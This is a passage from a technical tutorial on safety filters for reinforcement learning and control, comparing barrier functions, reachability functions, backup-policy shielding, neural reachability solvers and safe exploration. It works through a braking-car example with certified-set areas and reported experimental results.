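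| 3 | 5 m, 9.5 m/s | 0 m | 5.23 m, 7.75 m/s | 1.82 m |
| 6 | 2.45 m, 6.5 m/s | 0 m | 3.12 m, 5.49 m/s | 1.33 m |
| 10 | 0.45 m, 2.5 m/s | 0 m | 1.36 m, 2.64 m/s | 0.87 m |
| 13 | 0 m, 0 m/s | 0 m | 0.75 m, 1.07 m/s | 0.64 m |

The margin matters when something goes wrong. Suppose that after step 3 the brakes deliver 9 m/s² instead of 10, and both cars brake as hard as they can. The first car stops half a metre past the obstacle, and the second about 1.5 m short of it.

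The barrier can slow a car unnecessarily. It makes a car brake even if the car was going to turn off 3 m ahead and had no reason to slow down. In this example, though, the barrier reduces braking effort because it corrects a poor proposal. The first car's squared decelerations add up to 950 and the second's to about 645, since squaring penalizes a late hard stop more than a long moderate one. A policy that already chose its braking well could only lose reward from the extra restriction.

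The margin also shrinks if the policy keeps pushing the car forward. Once the second car is slower than 1 m/s, it moves forward by a tenth of the remaining distance at each step, so its margin approaches zero but never reaches it.

Yang and colleagues see the same difference in their simulations. With the same function and the same certified set, the predictive controller brakes earlier under the barrier constraint than under the reachability constraint. They chose the rate of 0.1 by experience, without checking that the inequality always has a solution. Their formula uses v²/20 as the stopping distance, so full braking still raises B by 0.05 at each step, and no action satisfies the inequality within half a metre of the boundary. With the exact stopping distance, full braking leaves B unchanged, which satisfies the inequality everywhere inside the set.

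A predictive controller can impose the barrier inequality at every step of its plan. Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this for a machine with unknown, random dynamics. Their program learns a model and a barrier together, using a sensor that labels nearby states as safe or unsafe, and discards planned trajectories that break the inequality. Because the next state is random, the inequality limits only the expected margin. The guarantee therefore bounds the probability of leaving the safe set within a stated number of steps, but does not cover all future time.

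### Predicting a backup manoeuvre

A designer who has a model can also compute F at the present state by simulation, without learning it. The simulation follows a backup policy, such as full braking, for a finite time T and checks two things: that the constraint holds all the way, and that the trajectory ends in a known invariant set. For the car, that set is a standstill short of the obstacle. If x₀, …, x_T are the simulated states and b is a function that is at most zero only in the invariant set, then:

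F(x₀) = max{h(x₀), …, h(x_T), b(x_T)}

F(x₀) ≤ 0 guarantees safety for all time even though the simulation is finite, for the same reason that the terminal constraint does in predictive control. Unlike a predictive controller, the program does not have to search for a plan.

In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) compare three methods built on this idea. Model predictive shielding simulates one step of the proposed policy followed by the backup. If that trajectory passes, the machine takes the proposed action, and otherwise it takes the backup action. With full braking as the backup, this gives the switching filter described above. Gatekeeper tries different times for switching to the backup and keeps the longest stretch of the proposed policy that still leads to a valid backup. Model predictive shielding is the special case of gatekeeper with only one switching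 time. The backup control barrier function applies the action nearest to the proposed one that satisfies a barrier inequality at every point of the predicted backup trajectory, and it never has to apply the backup action itself.

All three depend on the quality of the backup. Kim and colleagues point out that a filter may override a proposed policy that would have stayed safe, because it tests whether the backup manoeuvre works. For example, suppose the proposed policy brakes fully and the backup brakes at half force, with the car 8 m away at 10 m/s. After one step of full braking, the car is 7 m away at 9 m/s, and stopping at half force takes 8.55 m. Model predictive shielding therefore rejects full braking, applies half force and crashes. Its guarantee does not cover this starting state, since the backup could not have stopped the car from there either. If gatekeeper searches at least three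 steps ahead, it finds that the backup works after three steps of full braking, and lets the proposed policy continue.

A longer backup trajectory certifies more states. Ten steps of full braking can stop a car from speeds up to 10 m/s, but a car at 12 m/s fails the test even on an empty road because it is still moving when the simulation ends. According to *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, a longer trajectory also adds constraints and can make the filter's problem slow to solve. The paper therefore trains the backup policy to reach the invariant set quickly. Only the small invariant set and its simple controller need a proof, because the filter simulates the learned policy from the current state and, if the model is exact, detects any failure in advance.

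The task policy then trains with the filter as its last layer, and the learning signal passes through the filter's correction. In tests on lane keeping and on a looping manoeuvre by a quadrotor with ten state variables, the method was safe in every run and earned more reward than every method it was compared with. The theory guarantees that the final policy is optimal only among policies that the backup can certify, so a poor backup still limits the reward.

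### Smoothing the maximum

The maximum in F causes a practical problem for optimisers that rely on slopes. Where the worst moment jumps from one point of the trajectory to another, F has a kink, and the chosen action can jump as well. A standard remedy is the log-sum-exp function, which blends n values h₁, …, hₙ with a sharpness κ:

M = (1/κ) ln(e^{κh₁} + … + e^{κhₙ})

The sum contains the largest term e^{κ max h}, and it cannot exceed n times that term. Taking logarithms gives:

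max h ≤ M ≤ max h + ln(n)/κ

Requiring M ≤ 0 is safe because M is never below the true maximum. It also excludes some safe states, since M can exceed the true maximum by up to ln(n)/κ, the gap when all n values are equal.

A parked car produces the same value at every step. Suppose the car starts 6 m away at 10 m/s and brakes fully, stopping half a metre short. With κ = 10, M is about −0.47 if the prediction ends when the car stops. Each further step at a standstill adds another equal term, so M rises to about −0.26 after ten steps and exceeds zero after about 15 seconds. The filter would then classify a safely parked car as unsafe.

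With infinitely many terms, the sum diverges. Raising κ in proportion to ln(n) would keep the error constant for any finite n, but the function then approaches the kinked maximum again. Dividing the sum by n also keeps it finite, but the result lies at or below the true maximum, by up to ln(n)/κ, so it can miss a brief violation in a long trajectory.

### Infinitely many constraints at once

The backup barrier method avoids smoothing by imposing one inequality for each point of the predicted trajectory. In continuous time, even a two-second prediction produces infinitely many inequalities, and practitioners had checked only a finite sample of points. *Safety Filtering with an Infinite Number of Constraints* (Cohen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) shows when this sampling is justified.

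By their first theorem, a machine under a given controller stays in the safe set forever if and only if, at every state on the set's boundary, no constraint at its limit is getting worse. Constraints with margin left can be ignored at that instant. The theorem requires smoothly varying dynamics and, at each boundary state, a direction of movement that would improve all the constraints at their limits together.

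Imposing a barrier inequality on every constraint keeps the machine in the safe set, but it is stricter than necessary, and a badly chosen rate can leave the filter without a solution. Cohen and colleagues let the filter adjust the rate through one extra variable ω ≥ 0, which all the constraints share. For the car, the inequality becomes B(x') ≤ (1 − 0.1ω)B(x). At 8 m, the car must brake at −7.5 m/s² if ω = 1 but may coast if ω = 4. B is zero on the boundary of the set, so changing ω there does not weaken the condition that keeps the machine inside. The filter's objective penalizes moving ω away from its preferred value, because a larger ω reduces the early braking that the barrier was meant to provide.

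The paper proves that this problem has a solution throughout the safe set if, at each boundary state, some action strictly improves every constraint that is at its limit. The filter's output then varies continuously with the state. It also shows that a finite sample is enough if the constraints can hold with some margin. The designer tightens each sampled inequality by that margin and spaces the points closely enough that the constraints between them also hold. The required spacing depends on how quickly the constraints change and on how large the actions may be.

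In a small test, a point mass with limited acceleration had to stay within a distance of 1 from the origin. The test used a two-second backup trajectory and 42 sampled constraints. With a fixed rate, the filter had no solution at some states inside the safe set, but adding the shared variable gave it a solution at every state in the set.

The theory requires a closed and bounded family of constraints, such as one for each moment between zero and two seconds. An infinite time span is not bounded, so safety beyond the predicted period still depends on the invariant set at its end.

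### Whether a filter limits what a policy can learn

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove that filtering during training need not reduce performance. Researchers have often assumed that it does, because the policy never experiences the actions that the filter blocks. The theorem applies to a perfect filter, which leaves the policy's proposed action unchanged if it keeps the machine in the maximal safe set and otherwise replaces it with one that does.

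The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every training episode starts in the maximal safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the dynamics, rewards and filter do not change over time. Three results follow. Training never leaves the safe set, whatever the learning algorithm does. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges with the filter in place. If a policy's reward with the filter in place is within ε of the best possible, then the policy and filter together earn a reward within ε of the best safe policy's.

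The last result follows from treating the filter as part of the environment. A perfect filter leaves every safe policy unchanged, so all of them remain available to the learner. It also ensures that every executed action is safe, whatever the learner proposes, so no policy can score higher than the best safe one.

The filter has to stay in place after training. A policy that trained behind it may still propose coasting at 6 m, because the filter has always replaced that with braking at −5 m/s². Without the filter, the same policy would drive into the obstacle.

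The theorem doesn't cover most filters in use. The barrier with a rate of 0.1 changes a safe action at 8 m, so it isn't perfect even though its certified set is maximal. A filter based on the half-force policy excludes safe states. These filters may lower the best achievable reward.

Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car that had to reach a goal among obstacles or drive fast around a circle inside walls. Both filters used a learned fallback policy. One relied on the learned safety function, and the other simulated the fallback until the car stopped. Over five training runs per task, the simulating filter had no violations. The filter using the learned function had some, but fewer than constrained policy optimisation or ordinary soft actor-critic. Policies trained with either filter matched or exceeded the reward of those two methods. On the circle task, training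 with the simulating filter was also faster, perhaps because the car spent less time on attempts that ended at the wall. These results suggest that an imperfect filter can preserve performance, at least on tasks where good behaviour seldom requires the states it excludes.

### Acting from outside the certified set

A machine can be outside the certified set because it started there, because a disturbance pushed it out, or because the learned boundary was wrong. The problem the filter solves may then have no solution, so the controller needs a separate rule for this case.

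Outside the set, B is positive, and the barrier inequality B(x') ≤ 0.9B(x) requires it to fall by at least a tenth at each step. The safety index, a related function that Yang and colleagues also review, must instead fall by a fixed amount η at each step until it reaches zero. Cohen and colleagues note that imposing a barrier condition on a region around the set draws the machine back towards the set. But if B falls only in proportion to its value, it approaches zero without reaching it, and nothing guarantees that the machine respects its limit on the way.

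The car 8 m from the obstacle and moving at 10 m/s is outside the half-force safe set, with F_k = 2.5. If the filter applies the gentlest braking that reduces F_k by a tenth at each step, the car hits the obstacle in the thirteenth step at 2.6 m/s. The controller can instead ignore the proposed action and minimise F_k(x'), as feasible policy iteration does outside the safe set. Three steps of full braking then bring the car back into the certified set, and the filter can resume.

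Outside the maximal safe set, no rule can prevent the violation. When the car is 3 m from the obstacle and moving at 10 m/s, no action lowers the reachability function under full braking, so neither the barrier inequality nor the safety index with a positive η has a solution. Minimising F still selects full braking, so the car hits the obstacle at 7 m/s instead of 10 m/s.

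## Comparing conservativeness, computing cost and size of the certified set

A filter that prevents every crash can still be a poor choice, because it may also block safe behaviour. Its certified set may leave out states from which the machine could stay safe forever, or its constraint may forbid safe actions inside the set. The barrier inequality forbids safe actions even when its certified set is as large as possible, so the size of the set and the restrictions inside it need separate measures. Methods also differ in when they do their computing. Some need hours before deployment and then under a millisecond per decision, while a predictive controller needs no training but solves an optimisation problem at every step.

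### Measuring the braking car's sets

For the car, we can measure both losses as areas. Distances up to 10 m and speeds up to 10 m/s form a square with an area of 100. The exact stopping distance is v(v + 1)/20 at whole-number speeds and linear in between, so we can add up trapezoids to find the area under it, which is 19.25. The maximal safe set covers the remaining 80.75.

The tutorial by Yang and colleagues uses barrier functions of the form −d + kv². With k = 0.5, a state is certified as safe if d ≥ 0.5v², so within 10 m the speed can be at most 4.47 m/s. The area of the certified set is 10 × 4.47 − 4.47³/6, or about 29.8. At 10 m/s this barrier requires 50 m of road, although the car can stop in 5.5 m. With k = 0.05, the function is the tutorial's closed form −d + v²/20, and the area is 100 − 10³/60, or about 83.3. This is larger than the area of the maximal safe set because the formula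 leaves out the time steps.

To measure how restricted the actions are, we can ask in how much of each set the car may coast for one step.

| Constraint | Certified area | Unsafe states admitted | Safe states excluded | Area where the car may coast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check of the next two steps | 91.0 | 10.2 | 0 | 90.0 |
| Reachability, closed form v²/20 | 83.3 | 2.6 | 0 | 78.3 |
| Reachability, exact stopping distance | 80.75 | 0 | 0 | 75.75 |
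| Barrier with rate 0.1, exact stopping distance | 80.75 | 0 | 0 | 38.5 |
| Reachability of the half-force policy | 64.2 | 0 | 16.6 | 59.7 |
| Barrier with rate 0.1, −d + 0.5v² | 29.8 | 0.0 | 50.9 | 21.7 |

The reachability constraint and the barrier with the exact stopping distance certify the same states, so the size of the certified set does not distinguish them. But the reachability constraint forbids coasting in 6% of those states, while the barrier forbids it in 52%.

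The percentages also depend on the square. The barrier with k = 0.5 keeps 37% of the maximal safe set when distances run up to 10 m, but 85% when they run up to 100 m, because most of the added states are far from the obstacle and nearly any method accepts them. A published coverage figure therefore means little without the range of states used to compute it.

### The safety index

The safety index, which Liu and Tomizuka introduced in 2014, is another way to build a control invariant set by hand. It adds to the constraint function h its rates of change over time:

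φ = h + k₁ḣ + k₂ḧ + …

The designer adds enough terms for the action to affect φ directly. For the car, h = −d. The brakes change the speed before they change the distance, so one extra term is enough. Since the distance shrinks at the rate v, the index is φ = −d + kv. If a controller holds φ at zero, then v = d/k, so the speed falls in proportion to the remaining distance and the car never touches the obstacle. In general, the designer secures the same behaviour by choosing coefficients for which all roots of 1 + k₁s + k₂s² + … are negative real numbers.

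This argument assumes unlimited brakes. Holding v = d/k takes a deceleration of v/k, which at 10 m/s stays within 10 m/s² only if k is at least 1 s. To fit the set better to what the brakes can do, the designer may replace h with another function that is at most zero in the same states. The tutorial uses:

φ = 0.12 − dⁿ + kv

The 0.12 is a small buffer against numerical errors. A state is certified if both φ and h are at most zero, and φ must also be at most zero at the state that follows it.

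A design rule for n and k follows from the slope of the set's edge, where dⁿ = 0.12 + kv. Under full braking the car needs 0.1 s to lose 1 m/s, and in that time it covers about 0.1v metres. The edge must retreat at least that fast as the speed falls, or a car on the edge will cross it even with full brakes. The condition is hardest to meet at the highest speed, v_max, and there it becomes:

n(0.12 + k·v_max)^((n−1)/n) / k ≤ 10/v_max

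With v_max = 10 m/s the right-hand side is 1. Three choices of n show what the shape is worth.

| Setting | Left-hand side | Area where φ ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|
| n = 0.5, k = 0.23 | 0.90 | 79.5 |
| n = 1, k = 1 | 1 | 48.8 |
| n = 2, k = 5 | 2.83 | 52.7 |

Setting n = 0.5 works well because stopping distance grows roughly with the square of the speed, so its square root is roughly proportional to speed. Yang and colleagues describe the resulting set as equal to the maximal one. In the stepwise model, it is slightly smaller than the maximal set and contains only safe states. Setting n = 1 gives the set a straight edge. The smallest k that the rule then allows is 1, and the set leaves out about 40% of the safe states.

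The setting n = 2, k = 5 breaks the rule. A car 7.1 m away at 10 m/s has φ = −0.29 and counts as safe. Even one step of full braking leaves it 6.1 m away at 9 m/s, where φ = 7.9, so no action could have kept it in the set. The car could still stop with 1.6 m to spare, but the controller's problem no longer has a solution. Accordingly, in the tutorial's simulations, the region where this constraint can be met forever was smaller than the region where it can be met at the start.

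### What the braking experiments found

Yang and colleagues simulated a predictive controller with a ten-step objective under each kind of constraint. They ran an episode from every state on a plot of distance against speed, and marked the states from which the controller's problem had a solution at the start and those from which it still had one at every later step. The tutorial plots these regions but doesn't give their areas, so the numbers here come from the car model.

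When the controller enforced h ≤ 0 only over the next n = 2 steps, many trajectories that started inside the maximal safe set ended in a crash. In the car model, a controller that minimises effort under this two-step check stays safe from starting states covering only about 14 of the 100 units of area, although the check accepts 91. It crashes from every speed above 2 m/s, however far away the obstacle is, because it coasts until the obstacle is less than two steps away, and two steps of braking remove only 2 m/s.

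As the horizon grew, the accepted region shrank and the region of lasting safety expanded. At n = 10, both nearly matched the maximal safe set. Faster cars would need a longer horizon, which would require the controller to do more computation at every decision.

Under the barrier constraint the two regions coincided, as the theory of control invariant sets predicts. Lowering k from 0.5 to 0.05 reduced both kinds of conservativeness. The regions grew to roughly the maximal safe set, and inside them the car held its speed for a while before braking instead of braking at once.

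The safety index and the reachability function restricted the car less. With the safety index, the controller did not brake until the car reached the edge of the set, because the constraint limits only where the next state may be. The reachability constraint also allowed later braking than the barrier with k = 0.05, although the previous section showed that braking later is not always better.

### Partly trained policies under the same constraints

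The tutorial repeats the experiment with policies trained by region-wise improvement. The policy and the value function are networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. At iteration 10, all the policies had small safe sets, and cars starting at high speed crashed. By iteration 10,000, the safe sets under every constraint were close to the maximal safe set.

At iteration 10, the constraints differed in how well satisfying them predicted later safety. Under the ten-step check, the policy satisfied the constraint in some states from which it crashed more than ten steps later. Under the safety index and the reachability function, the policy satisfied the constraint at first but later violated it from many more states. A fast car well inside the set can't leave it in a single step, so even a nearly untrained policy satisfies the constraint there. Under the barrier constraint, the policy kept satisfying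 the constraint from almost all the states where it did so at first, because a policy heading for the edge exceeds the limit on the rate of change long before it arrives. Engineers monitoring a policy during training can therefore infer more from a satisfied barrier inequality than from a satisfied reachability constraint, even though the final sets are about equal.

In these braking tests, only the policy and its value function were learned. The reachability function F was given in closed form, so the results do not show how well a network can learn it.

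### A task where the function had to be learned

Yang and colleagues tested this on a unicycle, a simple model of a wheeled robot whose state is its position in the plane, speed and heading. It can accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s² and turn at up to 45 degrees per second. It earns reward for moving forward and must stay out of a circle of radius 0.5 m. No formula for the reachability function is available, so they trained a network to approximate it alongside the policy, using Fisac's discounted recursion.

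The handcrafted competitor was the barrier function

B = 0.7 − D − kḊ

where D is the distance to the circle's centre and Ḋ its rate of change. It gives up safe states by design. A unicycle that is just passing the obstacle 0.6 m from the centre has Ḋ = 0 and B = 0.1, so the barrier rejects it, although it is outside the circle and about to move away. In the simulations, some unicycles that started outside the barrier's certified set avoided the obstacle anyway.

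The learned function gave a significantly larger set than the barrier. Its set was close to the one a predictive controller achieved with a long horizon, but without the computation that horizon requires at every step. The trajectories shown avoided the obstacle.

The comparison favours the learned function in two ways. Part of the barrier's loss comes from the 0.2 m of padding in the number 0.7, which a better designer might have avoided. The plots also show only starts at 1 m/s with one heading, a two-dimensional slice of a four-dimensional set. Fisac's recursion is biased towards accepting unsafe states, so the larger learned set is evidence of an improvement only when combined with the crash-free trajectories. Still, the result supports the main practical argument for aggregation, that nobody had to guess the shape of the set.

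### Why grids become too expensive

The traditional way to compute the reachability function without guessing is to store its value at every point of a grid and apply the recursion at all points until the values settle. With 100 points per axis, the car's two state variables need 10⁴ values and the unicycle's four need 10⁸. A machine with six state variables needs 10¹², or about 4 terabytes at four bytes per value. At a billion updates per second, one pass over that grid would take 17 minutes, and one pass for a quadrotor with ten state variables would take about 3,200 years.

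Greater accuracy also multiplies the computation, since halving the grid spacing in six dimensions requires 64 times as many points. The tutorial mentions techniques that update safe sets at least ten times faster, such as adaptive grids and starting from an earlier solution. But at 100 points per axis, even a hundredfold speed-up allows only one more state variable. Splitting the machine into smaller systems avoids the problem, but the exact version works only if the parts do not depend on each other.

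### What neural approximation saves and what it loses

A neural network replaces the grid with a fixed number of parameters. DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021, samples states and times at random and trains the network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at those points. According to Yang and colleagues, the computation it requires grows with the complexity of the set it represents and not directly with the number of state variables. This helps only if the set is simple. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) reports that DeepReach needs more data to locate the boundary as systems become more complex, and that it has difficulty with systems that combine many state variables with complicated dynamics and constraints.

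DeepReach loses any assurance about the direction of the error. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConDR* that a network recovers the true function only if it satisfies the equation everywhere, which never happens in practice. The remaining error, called the residual, can have either sign. One sign makes the network exclude safe states, which is harmless, and the other makes it admit unsafe ones, which is dangerous. DeepReach penalizes both signs equally, so it can admit unsafe states as often as it excludes safe ones. A grid's errors come from its spacing, so an engineer can reduce them by refining the grid.

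The ConDR method trains the residual to stay at least a margin ε on the cautious side. A network could achieve this by labelling every state unsafe, so the loss has another term that keeps the function as close to the true one as the margin allows. With the signs used here, the exact solution of this modified problem lies between the true function and the true function plus ετ, where τ is the time the function covers. For the car, τ can be one second, which is enough to stop from 10 m/s. A margin of 0.1 m/s would then move the boundary by at most 10 cm and reduce the area by at most 1 of its 80.75 units.

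Givens and colleagues compared their method, ConDR, with two earlier neural solvers on systems with 3, 6, 9 and 13 state variables, the largest being a quadrotor. ConDR had the lowest rate of unsafe states classed as safe and the fewest collisions, and its filter intervened only slightly more often. When they adjusted all methods to the same rate of this error, ConDR excluded fewer states than the others, so its caution did not come just from rejecting more states. However, the theorem covers the exact solution, which the trained network only approximates. Sampling finitely many states gives a probabilistic estimate of the approximation error.

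### Larger systems in recent work

Some neural solvers now handle far more state variables. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* covers test problems with up to 80. DeepReach needs the function's slope in every direction, which is hard to learn where the function has kinks. The newer method needs only the function's values. If the dynamics depend linearly on the action, then in continuous time the safest action always lies at a limit of what the machine can do, so the program can try each control at its two limits and compare the network's values at the resulting next states. For the car, this means comparing full braking with coasting. The number of comparisons grows with the number of controls and disturbances, but not with the number of state variables. The paper also includes a trained filter for a small racing car that takes over 16,000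 sensor readings as input, and it avoided collisions on a physical car.

Such papers often measure accuracy by overlap, the volume shared by the learned and true sets divided by the volume of their union. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) compares the overlap of four neural methods, over three training runs each, on problems including a 7-dimensional racing car, a 13-dimensional quadrotor and a 40-dimensional benchmark. Its own method had the best overlap on the 40-dimensional problem and roughly matched the strongest competitor on most of the others.

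A high overlap is weak evidence of safety, though. For the braking car, the closed form v²/20 overlaps the maximal safe set by 97%, and the safety index with n = 0.5 overlaps it by 98%. The closed form's errors are all states that it counts as safe but from which the car will crash, while the index only leaves out states from which the car could have stopped.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* gives the most complete figures on both computation and the size of the certified set. Its method trains a backup policy and simulates it at every decision. All times are for a single NVIDIA V100 GPU.

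| | Lane keeping, 3 state variables | Quadrotor, 10 state variables, one limit | Quadrotor, three limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the backup policy | 14 min | 40 min | 43 min |
| Training the task policy | 4.35 h | 12.75 h | 14.38 h |
| One decision | 0.34 ms | 0.62 ms | 0.82 ms |

Safety depends only on the backup policy, which takes less than an hour to train, so most of the training time goes into the reward. The work in the most demanding part of the simulation grows with the cube of the number of state variables, so doubling that number multiplies the work by eight. On a grid, doubling it squares the number of points. Going from one limit to three almost tripled the number of inequalities in the filter's problem, from 110 to 312, but made each decision only about a third slower.

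On lane keeping, learning the backup policy enlarged the certified set by about 43% compared with a hand-designed backup, measured on a grid of 4.9 million states. In a separate test with a longer backup trajectory, the set reached 98.18% of the maximal set from a grid computation, on a slice at a speed of 5 m/s. The quadrotor has too many state variables for a grid computation, so the researchers measured the share of task-relevant states from which the backup could recover. Learning raised this share from 60% to 84%, and from 35.5% to 69.3% close to the height limit.

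The larger sets improved performance. The lane-keeping task asks the vehicle to follow a curve that leaves the permitted lane, so a good controller drives right up to the lane's limit. The typical sideways error was 0.53 m with the learned backup, 0.97 m with the hand-designed one and 1.75 m with a barrier function. All three were safe in each of 10,000 test episodes, so the differences in error show how much performance is lost to conservativeness at the same level of safety.

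In the quadrotor tests, filtering also made tracking less accurate when the policy had not learned to expect restrictions on its actions. With the filter added only after training, every flight was still safe, but tracking errors were 41% to 45% larger than for a policy trained with the filter in place.

### Using the decay function to train a barrier function

Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Synthesizing Control Barrier Functions With Feasible Region Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use an aggregate of the constraints to train a barrier function. A program can train a network as a barrier function from examples of states labelled safe or unsafe, but obtaining those labels is difficult.

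Safety labels often come from the constraint itself, with a state labeled safe if h ≤ 0 there. The braking car 5.2 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s would then be labeled safe although it is certain to crash, and no valid barrier function can match that label. Labels can also come from expert demonstrations. If the expert is a driver who always brakes at half force, the demonstrations can cover at most 64.2 of the 80.75 units of safe area, and the learned barrier function would exclude the rest.

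Feasible region iteration labels states using the constraint decay function, which it learns by repeatedly identifying and enlarging a policy's safe set. It labels the car at 5.2 m "unsafe" and the car at 6 m "safe". The function's jump at the boundary is harmless when the function is used only for labeling. The barrier function trained on these labels varies smoothly, so a controller can use it to limit how fast the margin shrinks.

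Yang, Zhang and colleagues report near-zero violations and rewards at least comparable to those of the other methods they tested. Results from outside the group are less consistent. When the inventors of a competing method ran the navigation tests described earlier, feasible region iteration failed on the racing car. Wrong labels may have caused this, because any error in the learned decay function carries over to the barrier function, but the published rates aren't enough to confirm it.

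### The methods side by side

The areas in this table refer to the braking car and its square of 100.

| Method | Needs a model? | Certified set | Online cost | Kind of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint repeated over n steps | Yes | Too large if n is small, near-maximal if n covers the slowest danger | Optimisation over n steps | None beyond the horizon, unless n is long enough |
| Handcrafted barrier function | Yes | Depends on the design, from 29.8 to 80.75 | One-step optimisation | All future time, if an allowed action always exists |
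| Safety index | Yes, including the limits on the actions | Depends on the shape, up to 79.5 for the settings above | One-step optimisation | All future time, if the design rule holds |
| Reachability function on a grid | Yes | Maximal, apart from grid error | Looking up stored values | Numerical, for few state variables |
| Aggregate learned from recorded steps | No | Approximates the policy's safe set and may include unsafe states | Network evaluation | Experimental |
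| Neural solver for the reachability equation | Yes | Approximates the maximal set over a finite time | Network evaluation | Probabilistic at best, from sampled states |
| Barrier function trained on decay-function labels | Not for the labels | Approximates the maximal set | One-step optimisation | Experimental |
| Learned backup policy with a filter | Yes | States from which the backup succeeds in time | Simulation and a small optimisation, 0.34 to 0.82 ms in the tests | All future time, if the model is exact |

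## Allowing for model error and random disturbances

Most of these guarantees assume an exact model, but brakes wear and winds push drones off course. If the designer knows how large such errors can be, F can describe the worst case, and a certified state is safe under any error within those limits. If the disturbances are random and have no known limit, the designer has to accept some probability of a violation, and even a tiny probability per step adds up over an infinite future.

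### Planning for the worst disturbance

Let w stand for everything the controller can't choose, so that the next state is x' = f(x, u, w), and suppose w always stays within known bounds. The worst-case reachability function satisfies:

F(x) = max{h(x), minᵤ max_w F(f(x, u, w))}

The controller picks the action that minimises F, and the disturbance then takes the value that maximises it. If the best action and the worst disturbance exist at every step, then F(x) ≤ 0 exactly when some policy satisfies the constraint forever under every permitted disturbance.

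Suppose the car's worn brakes deliver only 80% to 100% of the deceleration that the controller requests. In the worst case, full braking slows the car at 8 m/s², or 0.8 m/s per step. Stopping from 10 m/s then takes 0.1·(10 + 9.2 + 8.4 + … + 0.4) = 6.76 m instead of 5.5 m. A car 6 m away has a worst-case F of 0.76, so it counts as unsafe, although with good brakes it would stop half a metre short. In the earlier square of area 100, the certified area shrinks from 80.75 to 76.6.

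That is a modest sacrifice, but its size depends on the bounds. If they included complete brake failure, only states in which the car is already stationary would be certified. The calculation also assumes the worst value at every step, which is realistic for worn brakes but pessimistic for wind that keeps changing direction.

Shangguan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Safety in Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control for Disturbed High-Relative-Degree Systems*, also treat the disturbance as the controller's opponent in a game. Their barrier function and the correction they derive from it both grow without limit toward the edge of the safe set, so near the edge the correction outweighs any bounded disturbance. The basic form of this argument assumes the actuators have no limits. The car can brake at no more than 10 m/s², so its safety margin has to come from distance.

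### Reducing the uncertainty by safe exploration

Wide bounds make the certified set small. Data can narrow the bounds, but on a real machine the program can collect data only inside the certified set. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, study how far data collected this way can narrow the bounds and enlarge the set.

Their uncertain model gives a set of possible next states for each pair of a state and an action. It must always include the true next state. A feasible zone is a set of such pairs from which every possible next state again has an action in the zone, and in which every state meets the constraint. To find the largest zone, the program computes a worst-case version of the constraint decay function, γᴺ, where N is now the fewest steps in which any permitted sequence of transitions could lead to a violation:

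G(x, u) = c(x) + (1 − c(x)) γ max minᵤ' G(x', u')

The maximum runs over all next states x' that the model allows after action u. The recursion is still a contraction, so it has only one solution, and the largest zone consists of the pairs where G = 0. For the car at 6 m and 10 m/s with uncertain brakes, the worst case under full braking is a violation at step 9, so G = 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.914. With an exact model of good brakes, G would be 0.

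The method, called safe equilibrium exploration, alternates between two steps:

1. Find the largest feasible zone under the current uncertain model.
2. Try every pair in that zone, replace its possible next states with the one observed, and use these observations to rule out next states elsewhere.

The second step needs an assumption that connects explored pairs to unexplored ones. The paper proves that the largest zone under one model can grow under a new model only if the new model rules out some transition outside the zone. The paper therefore assumes that the dynamics are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the distance between two next states is at most L times the distance between the pairs that led to them.

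A simplified brake test shows how this helps. Suppose full braking slows a car at 10 m/s² at every speed. The designer knows only that the deceleration is at least 6 m/s², depends on speed alone, and changes by at most 0.5 m/s² for each 1 m/s of speed. With 6.9 m of clear road, the car can safely test its brakes only up to 8.8 m/s. Testing at 10 m/s is not yet safe, because at 6 m/s² the car could need 8.84 m to stop. The tests show 10 m/s² at all speeds up to 8.8 m/s, so the deceleration at 10 m/s must be at least 9.4 m/s². The car then needs at most 5.57 m to stop from 10 m/s, so it can safely test its brakes at that speed too.

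Yang and colleagues prove that the set of possible transitions never grows from one round to the next and the feasible zone never shrinks. A zone that was safe under the old model stays safe under the new one because the new model adds no possible next states. The process reaches what the paper calls the equilibrium of safe exploration when neither the set nor the zone changes any more. With finitely many states and actions, this takes finitely many rounds. The final zone can still be smaller than the true one, since the program may be unable to infer from safe data that some safe actions are safe.

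Ruling out every impossible transition is computationally hard. For each candidate, the program would have to check whether any complete Lipschitz model contains it, which amounts to searching a large graph for a fully connected group of points. The practical algorithm uses a weaker test, deleting a candidate if, for some other pair, all remaining next states are too far away. This never deletes a true transition if L is large enough, but it leaves some impossible ones.

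The experiments used three small simulated systems: a point mass that speeds up or slows down, a pendulum, and a unicycle that steers around an obstacle. The last column gives the size of the explored zone relative to the largest zone under the true model.

| System and setting | Rounds | Share of the true zone |
|---|---|---|
| Point mass, standard setting (L = 1.73) | 8 | 100% |
| Point mass, L = 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
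| Point mass, L = 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| Point mass, model exact at only one pair at the start | 1 | 0.04% |
| Pendulum, standard setting | 14 | 52.05% |
| Pendulum, exact over more states at the start | 7 | 62.71% |
| Pendulum, larger initial uncertainty | 6 | 10.10% |
| Unicycle | 10 | 95.78% |

The true Lipschitz constant of the point mass is 1.73. Overestimating it by 10% added only two rounds, but overestimating it by 16% stopped exploration almost at once. Underestimating it is worse, because the program could rule out true transitions and classify unsafe actions as safe. The paper suggests starting with a high estimate and lowering it gradually. It also describes a statistical way to estimate the constant from recorded data, though this estimate can also be too low.

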